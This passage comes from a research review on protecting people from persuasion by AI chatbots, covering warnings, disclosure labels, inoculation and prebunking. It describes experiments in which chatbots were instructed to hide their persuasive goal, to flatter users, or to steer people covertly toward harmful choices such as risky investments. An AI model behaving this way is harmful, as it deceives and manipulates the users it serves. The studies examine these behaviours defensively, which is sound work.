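Forewarned people can give the source less weight or, if they have time, prepare counterarguments. In a 1965 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told secondary-school students that they would hear a talk on why teenagers should not be allowed to drive. Students who learned this ten minutes ahead were harder to persuade than students who learned it just before the talk. Petty and Cacioppo found in 1977 that warned students used the time before a talk to think of objections. Students who received no warning but spent that time writing down their thoughts on the topic also became more resistant.

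A warning that a speaker intends to persuade can work even if the message follows immediately, because it changes how people listen. But it seems to work only if they care about the outcome. In a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, the warning reduced persuasion among students who thought a proposal would affect them and made little difference to the others.

Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined the research on forewarning in two meta-analyses published in 2003. Warned people changed their minds less than unwarned people in studies that measured attitudes after the message. Other studies measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, and their results depended on the topic. People tended to move towards the position they expected to hear when they cared little about the subject, perhaps because agreeing early spared them the embarrassment of giving in later.

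In experiments with AI, researchers usually warn participants immediately before the chat. Participants have no time to prepare, so any protection must come mostly from how they read and answer the chatbot's messages.

### A short warning before a political conversation

Orchinik and Rand warned people that chatbots can be instructed to persuade, and told them that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of five answers, including one on which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. Some also learned which answer the model would argue for.

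| Experiment and warning | Reduction in attitude change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| 15 questions, general warning | 3.2 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| 15 questions, general warning plus the model's goal | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Orchinik and Rand combined the results as percentages and found that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Naming the model's goal added almost nothing to the effect of the general warning, although the second experiment, with about 400 people in each group, may have been too small to detect a difference of a point or two.

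The same results look less impressive in points. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points, and people who saw no warning had moved by an average of 8.42, so the warnings seem to have removed only a quarter of the change. The two averages, however, give different weight to different topics. Suppose that a warning halves attitude change on each of two topics:

| | Change without warning | Change with warning | Reduction |
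|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Topic B | 14 | 7 | 7 |

If the estimate for topic A is much more precise and counts ten times as much as the estimate for the other topic, the average reduction is 2 points. The simple average of the changes without a warning is 8.5 points. Dividing 2 by 8.5 gives 24%, although the true reduction is 50% for both topics. The real data are similar. Unwarned people moved by very different amounts in different comparisons, so the interval around 8.42 runs from 0.5 to 16.3. The housing experiment also measured the reduction about three times as precisely as the other experiment.

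Averaging percentages pushes the overall figure upwards. If an unwarned group happens to move a long way by chance, the warning seems to remove a larger share of the change, and that percentage also appears more precise, so it counts for more in the average. This may also explain why the pooled percentage is 8.3 standard errors from zero, while the pooled reduction in points, from the same conversations, is only 3.0 standard errors from zero. The experiments are good evidence that the warning works, but "about half" is a rougher estimate than its interval suggests.

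The 8.42-point figure includes an unknown amount of regression to the mean, because the models mostly argued against people's starting positions. This doesn't bias the comparison between warned and unwarned people, but the warning may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than of the measured total. If 2 of every 8 points were regression to the mean, a warning that cut the total from 8 to 4 would have removed two-thirds of the persuasion rather than half.

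### Labels that name only the source

Governments have mostly required only a notice that the user is dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this of chatbot providers since August 2026. Such a notice helps people resist persuasion only if they give less weight to an AI's arguments than to a person's.

Warnings about AI persuasion and knowledge of how it works mostly don't make people more resistant to it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants saw the message labeled as written by an AI, others saw it labeled as written by a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but it had no significant effect on their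 opinions, on how accurate they thought the message was, or on whether they would share it.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, people who learned that advice came from an AI thought its source less competent but rated the advice just as highly and were as willing to use it. Labels may therefore change what people say about a source more readily than what they believe.

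*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In the study, 1,500 British adults each talked with a version of GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them in the levers study. The chatbot was given the most effective prompt from that earlier study, which instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. Before the chat, a third of the participants saw an "AI generated" label. Another third saw the label, the position the chatbot would defend, the opening of its instructions, and a statement that it had been told to hide its purpose. A banner repeated the main message throughout the conversation.

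| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

This is strong evidence that the label does very little, because the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label (98% of those who saw it remembered it), but they learned nothing new from it, because nearly everyone in all three groups knew they had talked to an AI. Of the people who saw no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one.

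The fuller disclosure was effective even though people could have guessed much of it. All participants knew that the chatbot spoke for "a campaign promoting this policy", but this did not protect those who saw no disclosure. They may not have thought about the campaign's purpose while they were chatting, as Campbell and Kirmani's results would suggest. Or the disclosure may have worked because it revealed that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal, which would make most people suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure only as a whole, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning had a similar effect without mentioning secret orders, so mentioning them is probably not essential.

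The disclosure also damaged the campaign's reputation. People who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it, whereas the AI label had no such effect. A campaign therefore has two reasons not to disclose its purpose voluntarily, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be required and open to audit.

### Warnings about an AI that tells the truth

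In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings in conversations where the AI argued for the expert view, rather than for one side of a political question with no simply correct answer. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 had three rounds to change each person's mind and was told to be persuasive but truthful.

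Before the conversation, some Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some Democrats read that it leaned right. A stronger version of the warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

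| What people read | Fall in the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT is biased against your side | 0.93 |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced the AI's influence by 28% (interval 16% to 40%) and the milder one by 23%. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their mistaken belief, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. As in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, some of the change without a warning was probably drift, since DiGiuseppe and Robison had selected people who endorsed the belief when first asked.

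Both versions of the stronger warning used real photographs and facts about Altman, but the different selections created opposite impressions of the company. Neither impression was relevant to whether rent control works. A warning can mislead with true facts just as a chatbot can, and politicians who call an AI biased could make their supporters resist its accurate corrections as well as its errors.

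The conversations also give some idea of how warnings work. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, according to another AI model that compared the transcripts in pairs, and they were not noticeably more dismissive. If they had simply discounted a biased source, they might have written less and brushed its arguments aside. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants likewise reported arguing back more after the full disclosure, by half a point on a seven-point scale. That evidence is weaker because they answered this question after giving their final opinion, so people who had not changed their minds may have assumed that they must have been critical.

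Arguing back did not make people more accurate here, because they were arguing against well-supported claims. Partisan warnings also had broader downsides than Orchinik and Rand's. People who saw the stronger partisan warning trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general (by 0.10 standard deviations) and were less willing to let one challenge their opinions again (by 0.20).

A fourth group read that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as final authorities on contested issues. This even-handed notice had no detectable effect on persuasion. It was partly reassuring, and it gave people no reason to think the bias would work against them.

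### Playing the part of a language model

People might also resist AI better if they understood how it learns to produce persuasive text. *Train Yourself as an LLM* tested this with LLMimic, a lesson of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model in training. They first predict the next word of a text, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. Examples show how a model can pick up stereotypes or learn to use emotional appeals and personal details. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

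Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money out of people by any means, and the third helped them book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" hotels. People who had taken the lesson had 42% lower odds of giving money or choosing a promoted hotel. If half of the comparison group had given in, about 37% of the trained group would have. But the interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Participants also knew the money was imaginary, which makes it easy to be generous and may have made them less careful.

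Success rates were lower after the lesson for all three chatbots, so the charity lost support along with the swindler. The researchers still see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($72 against $63) and less to the swindler ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the lesson influenced who refused, so the groups are no longer comparable. With fewer than 50 people for each combination of lesson and chatbot, a few large payments could also produce such differences.

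Trained participants also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the comparison group did, which the researchers again interpret as encouraging. But when the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the chatbots' sentences, it labeled 23% of the hotel chatbot's sentences as exploiting biases in how people handle information, compared with 9% of the swindler's. It labeled another 15% of the hotel chatbot's sentences as appeals to scarcity. People who have learned to spot manipulation should probably have trusted the hotel chatbot less.

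It is also unclear why the lesson worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but those scores did not predict who gave in. The questionnaire asked people to rate their own abilities, which may have little to do with how they handle a request for money. Trust in AI didn't explain the effect either, since it fell by similar amounts after the lesson and after the video. The lesson may have worked as a disguised warning. Participants wrote persuasive messages and saw examples of manipulation, so they may already have been thinking about persuasion when they reached the chatbot. If so, a short warning might have worked as well as the 15-minute lesson, but the experiment did not include one.

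General lessons about AI can also fail. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru taught a small group of secondary-school students about ChatGPT's limitations, then gave them puzzles with its recommendations, half of which were wrong. The lesson did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong recommendations, but it made them ignore more of the right ones.

### Warnings about flattery

Chatbots can influence people by agreeing with them as well as by arguing. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the conflict than people who used a non-flattering one. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more eager to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so users may have had fewer reminders to consider that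 person's point of view.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a banner above the chat could counter a sycophantic chatbot's influence. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever the person had done as reasonable. One group saw no banner, and a second was told only that the chatbot was an AI. A third read that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth also read that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

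Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and be less inclined to return to it, but the effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). Neither warning reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The plain AI label had no effect on any of these measures.

The title's conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to count a warning as having no meaningful effect only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. One of their four tests of the flattery warnings met this standard. People who saw a warning felt slightly less in the right, by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, which could be chance or a small real benefit. Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering AI, so the results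 can't show what share of the AI's influence the warnings removed. If flattery makes people feel 0.2 standard deviations more in the right, a warning that halved this effect would produce a difference of 0.1, which an experiment of this size would miss more than half the time.

Even so, the warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not reduce. They cite a 2010 study by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, in which compliments still influenced people who recognised them as insincere. They also suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. The warnings' wording makes this easy, because people who feel sure they are right will not think a warning about being wrong applies to them.

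### What the effective warnings have in common

Lower trust in a chatbot is evidently not enough to protect people from it, perhaps partly because they judge the arguments more than the source. In *Just the Facts* (2026), 584 people who had become less convinced of a conspiracy theory after talking to an AI explained what had persuaded them. The great majority mentioned its facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but these answers fit the failure of AI labels, which give people no reason to doubt a fact. If people know that a chatbot is defending a side, they have a reason to ask what it has left out.

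The effective warnings also gave people something to do during the conversation. Someone who knows that a chatbot will argue for a policy can look for arguments against it. Someone who knows only that an AI may be biased, but not in which direction, has less idea what to look for. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did not specify a direction either, but its readers could infer one once the model started arguing with them.

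This may be why flattery is harder to resist, since people seldom look for objections to the view that they were right. But agreement can't be the whole explanation, because in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment the disclosure increased arguing back about as much among people who already supported the policy as among opponents. The studies also differ in what participants were told. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew for certain that the chatbot had instructions to influence them, while Ibrahim and colleagues' participants learned only that theirs might flatter them. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to show some users of a flattering chatbot its actual instructions.

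Knowing the persuader's goal doesn't always help. In the e-book experiment, disclosing the promotion reduced the chatbot's advantage over an ordinary search engine by only about 15%, and that reduction may have been due to chance. One explanation, based on Petty and Cacioppo's work on involvement, is that a person choosing between two unfamiliar novels has no position to defend and loses little by taking the promoted one, so the warning gives them no strong reason to argue.

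Nobody has yet shown that a warning about AI helps people tell honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. Warnings removed about half of the influence of one-sided political chatbots and about a quarter of the influence of a truthful one, but the experiments used different warnings, topics and scales, so the difference is weak evidence of such an effect. If the same warning reduces honest and dishonest influence equally, it will be useful only where the people who issue it know which chatbots warrant it. A compulsory disclosure on campaign chatbots could meet that condition, at least for campaigns that obey the law.

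Persuasive chatbots that don't disclose their purpose might benefit when others do. Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false headlines seem more accurate, apparently because readers assumed that someone had checked them. If people come to expect a disclosure on every persuasive chatbot, they may assume that a chatbot without one is neutral.

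### Duration and habituation

All of these experiments measured the effect of the warning or lesson in the same session, so nobody knows whether a warning would still protect someone days later. A general warning could work like a lesson and apply to every later conversation. But if it works by reminding people of the persuader's motive, they may need to see it each time.

It is also unknown whether the difference between warned and unwarned people lasts, though it will shrink as the persuasion itself fades. If a warning halved the persuasive effect throughout, and that effect faded as much as it did in the experiments against champion debaters, the two groups would be about one point apart after five to ten months.

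The gap could close faster if people remember a chatbot's claims and forget the warning. Psychologists call the resulting growth in persuasion the sleeper effect. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín concluded in a 2004 meta-analysis that it is stronger when people learn after the message, rather than before it, that the source is unreliable. This is a reason to put warnings at the start of a conversation, where they can lead people to question each claim as they read it. People may remember those doubts even after they forget who made the claim.

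Habituation could be a bigger problem. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the disclosure may lose some of its effect as people get used to it. Their participants had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, and for most it was probably the first of its kind they had seen. Outside an experiment, people could dismiss it at once, as most employees in the hospital phishing trial did with their training page. A notice on every chatbot would also appear mostly in conversations where nothing is wrong, so people would learn to ignore it.

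Persuaders could also adapt to warnings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave their chatbot no information about who had seen the disclosure, so it could not respond to it. A campaign could instruct its chatbot to admit its purpose cheerfully, invite the user to check its sources and then make the same case. Under the persuasion knowledge model, people can recognise a persuader's purpose and still decide that the persuader is fair, and a frank admission might lead them to that decision. No experiment has tested a chatbot that responds to a warning about itself.

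## Practice against weakened arguments: inoculation and prebunking

Inoculation gives people objections before they meet an argument, or has them practise finding some, whereas a warning leaves them to find their own. The social psychologist William McGuire proposed it in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one. He showed people a weak argument against something they believed, together with a refutation, and later exposed them to a stronger attack. Researchers who use the method against false news often call it prebunking, because the refutation comes before the false claim.

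### McGuire's method

McGuire worked with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. He reasoned that people who have never heard such a belief challenged have had no reason to defend it and no practice in doing so. Inoculation addresses the first problem with a threat, which shows people that their belief is open to attack and should motivate them to defend it, and the second with a refutation, which shows them how. The opposing arguments have to be weak, or the inoculation itself will change people's minds. McGuire found that inoculation protected people's beliefs better than a supportive defence, which only gives them more reasons for what they already believe.

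Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, describe an online course called MindFort that follows McGuire's design and even uses his 15-point scale. Its lesson on dental hygiene has five steps:

1. The learner reads a true claim and rates how certain they are of it.
2. A chatbot named Forty, based on GPT-4o, pretends to take the opposite side. It raises common misconceptions and helps the learner disprove them, building on the learner's own reasons.
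3. The learner rates the claim again, which shows whether the practice itself has weakened the belief.
4. The learner reads a convincing five-paragraph essay against the claim, which misuses citations to support its errors.
5. The learner rates the claim a third time. The less certainty has fallen since step 3, the more resistant the learner is.

John Banas and Stephen Rains combined about fifty years of such experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis. Inoculated people were more resistant than untreated people by about 0.4 standard deviations, which means the average inoculated person was more resistant than roughly two-thirds of the untreated group. The protection was equally strong whether or not the lesson had covered the arguments used in the later attack. It began to fade after about two weeks.

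Banas and Rains did not find that a greater sense of threat produced more resistance, so part of McGuire's explanation remains doubtful. People who resist arguments that the lesson never mentioned may have learned how to refute arguments on the subject, or they may have become unwilling to listen to any. Researchers cannot tell which happened from an experiment that only attacks true beliefs.

### From single arguments to general techniques

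Refuting false claims one at a time requires knowing which ones people will meet, so researchers began to teach people about the techniques that many false claims share. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* examines this approach. Researchers also replaced reading with games. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* describes Bad News, a game by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden in which players play someone who spreads false news and learn six common strategies by using them. The idea is that people who have used a strategy themselves will recognise it later.

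Videos reach more people than games do. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five short videos on emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomized experiments with 6,464 participants, the videos made people better at recognising these techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The team then ran videos as advertisements on YouTube and gave 22,632 users a one-question quiz within a day. People who had seen a video were about 5 to 10% better at naming the technique.

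A later campaign on Instagram seemed to do much better. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation. The advertisement used an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", as a weakened example of the technique. One to ten days later, a poll in the users' feeds asked them to identify the technique in another invented headline.

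| | Correct after 1 to 10 days | Correct after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the video | 59.6% | 66.4% |
| Control group | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Difference | 21.4 points | 22.2 points |

The first poll had 806 respondents, half from each group, and the 95% interval for the difference is 14.6 to 28.0 points. But Instagram's advertising system did not allow full randomization, and people in the video group were polled only if they had watched at least half of the video. Those people were also about four times as likely to answer the poll as people in the control group (0.9% against 0.2%). The respondents who had seen the video may therefore have been more attentive to begin with, which could also explain why users in that group clicked on a link about inoculation three times as often.

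Selection could also explain why the difference lasted five months, since the effect of a 19-second lesson would normally fade in that time but a difference in who answers the poll would not. The second poll may also have reached different people from the first. Finally, the poll offered only two answers about one manipulative headline, so someone who had learned to call everything manipulative would have answered correctly.

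### Decay and boosters

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how long protection lasts, from five longitudinal experiments with 11,759 participants in total. Texts and videos could still protect people after a month, while the effect of a game faded sooner. How well people remembered the lesson was a leading predictor of how much protection they kept.

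People forget the lesson, so reminding them of it may help. According to *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary by the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics, people who received a memory-focused reminder about ten days after watching a video kept all of the original effect at 30 days, while the others kept about 86%. That is a modest gain, and boosters did not significantly help people who had learned from a text or a game.

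According to earlier work that van der Linden and colleagues describe, short lessons about one technique stay effective longer than broader ones because they are easier to remember. Broader lessons could prepare people for more of the techniques a chatbot might use, but people may forget them before they help.

### Suspicion or discernment

The main criticism of inoculation is that it may teach people to distrust everything. Early studies of the games mostly compared average ratings of false items before and after play, which cannot show whether players got better at telling true from false or just became more suspicious in general.

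Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. For each group, they measured the probability that a randomly chosen false headline would seem less reliable than a randomly chosen true one. A general rise in suspicion leaves this probability unchanged because it lowers the ratings of both. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not raise this probability, so they had shifted c (general suspicion) without raising d′ (the ability to tell true headlines from false ones).

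In five experiments with 7,286 participants, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2024 that inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at recognising manipulation but no better at telling true content from false. Their judgments of truth improved only when the researchers combined the inoculation with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to think about whether content is true.

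Recognising a technique is a poor guide to truth if true stories use it too. If half of false headlines and 40% of true ones used emotional language, a perfectly trained reader who rejected every emotional headline and accepted the rest would have a d′ of only 0.25. Untrained people averaged 1.19 in the pooled headline experiments. A reader who also used ordinary knowledge would do better, but mostly because of the knowledge. The accuracy prompt may have helped by reminding people to use that knowledge.

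People may also fail to use the lesson outside a test. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that studies usually ask people directly whether a post uses a technique, whereas nobody asks them this in everyday browsing. The researchers' own tests in a simulated feed found limited benefits.

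The most demanding test of inoculation is whether it protects people's beliefs when they read misinformation. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues randomly assigned 3,007 Americans to read either a lesson about fake experts or an article about an airline. The lesson explained how tobacco companies had used people with irrelevant qualifications to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, then applied the point to climate change and genetically modified food. Afterwards, participants chose among headlines and read a misleading petition about one of those two subjects.

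Inoculated people were less likely to click on headlines quoting fake experts, but no more likely to click on headlines quoting real ones. Their beliefs became more accurate about climate change but not about genetically modified food. The lesson did not offset the damage the petition did to people's beliefs on either subject, even though 93% of those who read the lesson could later identify the tactic. The lesson may therefore help people avoid misinformation more than it helps them resist misinformation they have read.

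Supporters of inoculation reply that a meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, covering 37,075 participants, found that it improved discrimination without adding bias. They also argue that recognising manipulation is worth teaching in its own right. van der Linden and colleagues note that even official sources can frighten people about a dubious claim, and that a true warning about climate change doesn't need scare tactics. In the supporters' view, inoculation helps people notice emotional manipulation, and an accuracy prompt can be added to help them judge what is true.

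The meta-analysis is good evidence that inoculation in general does more than create distrust, since it covers far more studies than the reanalysis of two games. But "better discrimination" can mean recognizing manipulative techniques or telling true claims from false ones. In the video experiments, participants judged posts that came in manipulative and neutral versions, so anyone who could spot the technique would do well. Pennycook and colleagues agree that people learn to do this. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the skill helps when a claim's truth has little to do with its tone, and the critics have better evidence on that question.

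### Chatbots as trainers

Unlike a leaflet or video, a chatbot can adapt a lesson to each learner. In the MindFort experiment, 61 people each went through four conditions: training with the chatbot, reading a supportive essay, writing their own refutations, and no training. In each condition, they then read a misleading essay. The first column below shows how much certainty the misleading essay removed. The second also includes any change during the training.

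| Training | Fall after the misleading essay | Total fall since the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Reading | 1.80 | 0.54 |
| Writing | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Chatbot | 0.50 | 1.35 |

The overall test across the four conditions was not significant (p = .09), although the chatbot seems clearly best in the first column and differed significantly from no training when Szabó and colleagues compared the two directly. When they allowed for differences between people and topics, the chatbot's estimated benefit was only 0.32 points, which could easily be chance (p = .39).

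Reading did best in the second column. Certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot training, so a later fall of 0.50 should have left a total fall of about 0.26, not 1.35. The researchers excluded outliers before the analysis, which may explain the mismatch and suggests that a few people strongly influenced the results. The experiment shows that people can practise refutation with a chatbot, but not that this works better than reading an essay.

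*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, conducted with 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 American election. The researchers used GPT-4o to refute rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. About nine in ten participants talked with a chatbot, and the rest read an article with the same content. A control group received AI-written material on neutral topics. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims.

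Belief in the rumours, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.32 points lower in the prebunked group than in the control group. The difference was still 0.20 points when 4,385 participants answered again about a week later, after the election. The articles raised belief by about 0.19 points in the control group, while belief fell by about 0.13 points in the prebunked group. The refutations therefore did more than cancel the articles' effect, though that effect was small. Participants started with an average belief of 4.7, so many had probably heard similar rumours before, and the lesson must have worked partly as a correction.

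Prebunking also lowered belief in the set of rumours that the lesson had not mentioned, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 a week later. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to election rumours. It could also reflect a general reluctance to agree with claims about electoral fraud, which the study can't rule out because its rumour questions included no true reports of irregularities. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points, but the difference was no longer detectable after the result.

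The article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, but only 624 people read articles, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. A cheap text may be enough to pass on a few facts. A chatbot has more to offer when people need to practise answering someone who argues back, but neither experiment tested participants against such an opponent.

### Direct tests against a manipulative AI

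The clearest direct test of prebunking is a small study, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), in which 150 people used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points in the two conversations, the researchers instructed the model to manipulate participants through flattery, bias towards a brand, claims of human experience, unrequested topics or harmful suggestions. Some participants first read a briefing that defined these five tactics, while others read it and then wrote a manipulative message of their own, much as players do in Bad News.

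Two other groups had no briefing. Instead, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI model detected a tactic. One group could dismiss the alert, and the other had to write a reply before continuing.

| Protection | Manipulative suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alert during the chat | 53.7% |
| Alert with compulsory reply | 63.0% |

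Only the dismissible alert reduced acceptance significantly. With just 30 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a useful effect of prebunking, and both briefed groups came close to differing significantly from the control group (p = .073 after correction for multiple tests). Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not combine the two briefed groups, but doing so from their published averages gives a reduction of about 12 percentage points (95% interval roughly 4 to 20). This unplanned calculation suggests that prebunking helped. The writing exercise seems to have added nothing.

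Conditions favoured the participants, because the briefing covered exactly the tactics the AI used a few minutes later. The study also reported no results for the AI's honest suggestions, so the briefing may have made people refuse good advice as well. The benefit was clear in one case, where half of the control group chose a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible alert.

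People could mark any of the ten messages as manipulative, but 80% marked none. The alert reduced acceptance without making people mark more messages, so a person can evidently resist a tactic without reporting it. In Chun and colleagues' experiment, participants could name a tactic but still not resist it. Quizzes about recognising techniques, like those on YouTube and Instagram, may therefore be poor predictors of how people will behave with a manipulative chatbot.

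A larger experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), also gave some people help during the conversation. In it, 488 people asked for advice from a version of Gemini that was secretly steering them towards a harmful goal, such as taking high risks with their money. The model could use each of 17 tactics up to three times, and it backed off when people resisted. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a label that they could open to see the tactic and the hidden motive.

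People who saw the labels shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the AI's goal. This is the best evidence that help can keep up with a persuader that changes its technique, but the labels came from the AI's own record of which tactic it had planned to use, which no real user would have. When the researchers tried to label replies from the text alone, two people agreed only moderately and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The notice by itself may have produced much of the benefit, as the general warning did in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Since every conversation was manipulative, the result shows that the labels helped people resist manipulation, but not that they helped people tell it apart from honest persuasion.

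The role-playing lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM* also resembled inoculation, but it made people more resistant to both a charity's chatbot and a scammer's.

### When the persuader argues with facts

These direct tests involved flattery, pressure and biased recommendations, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that political chatbots persuade best with facts and evidence. Someone who has learned to notice frightening language would find little of it in a calm reply containing a dozen statistics. They might even take the absence of emotional language as a sign of honesty, though no one has tested this.

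A more suitable lesson would teach people to notice selective evidence, for example by showing them an argument built from true facts and then revealing what it left out. McGuire's original approach, which refutes particular arguments, might also work on subjects where the arguments are predictable. But a chatbot can concede one objection and move on to another argument, which the misleading essay in the MindFort lesson could not do. The protection against unfamiliar arguments that Banas and Rains reported would then matter most, but all the evidence for it comes from one-way messages.

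Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes using the AI's own failures as the weakened dose. In this approach, students first trust a chatbot too much, then discover that it has flattered them or invented a source, and finally learn which answers to accept and which to check. Komissarov doubts that a short video can replace the experience of being fooled. The proposal is based on informal observations from teaching, and Komissarov says it has not been tested empirically.

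The advice experiments by Jones and colleagues give inoculation some indirect support, since people followed a misleading AI less often after learning that its earlier answers were wrong. But they were still talking to the same adviser, so they may have learned to distrust only that one. Testing inoculation would require giving people a new chatbot, honest for some and misleading for others, preferably a few weeks later.

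## Arguing back and checking claims outside the conversation

Few people will train in refutation before using a chatbot, but anyone can object to a doubtful claim or leave the conversation to look it up. People who object have to contend with the chatbot's replies at its pace. Looking the claim up avoids that problem, but whether it helps depends on what they find.

### Why objections protect an attitude

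Psychologists call thinking of objections counterarguing. It can protect an attitude because an objection weakens the argument it answers, and looking for one reminds people of their own reasons for it. Anthony Greenwald proposed in 1968 that people's own thoughts about a message persuade them more than the message itself, and that they remember those thoughts better.

Early experiments tested this by making it hard to counterargue. In 1964, Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby played fraternity members a speech attacking fraternities. Members who watched a funny, unrelated film during the speech tended to change their minds more than those who watched the speaker, presumably because the film kept them from silently arguing back. In 1976, Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock found that distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. Being free to argue back silently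 therefore seems to help people tell good arguments from bad, at least when they can spot the flaws in a bad one.

Arguing back may do harm when it fails. Derek Rucker and Petty reported in 2004 that people who tried to find fault with a strong message, and couldn't, changed their attitudes about as much as other people did but were more certain of their new attitudes. A chatbot that answers every objection could have the same effect, although the experiment used a fixed message.

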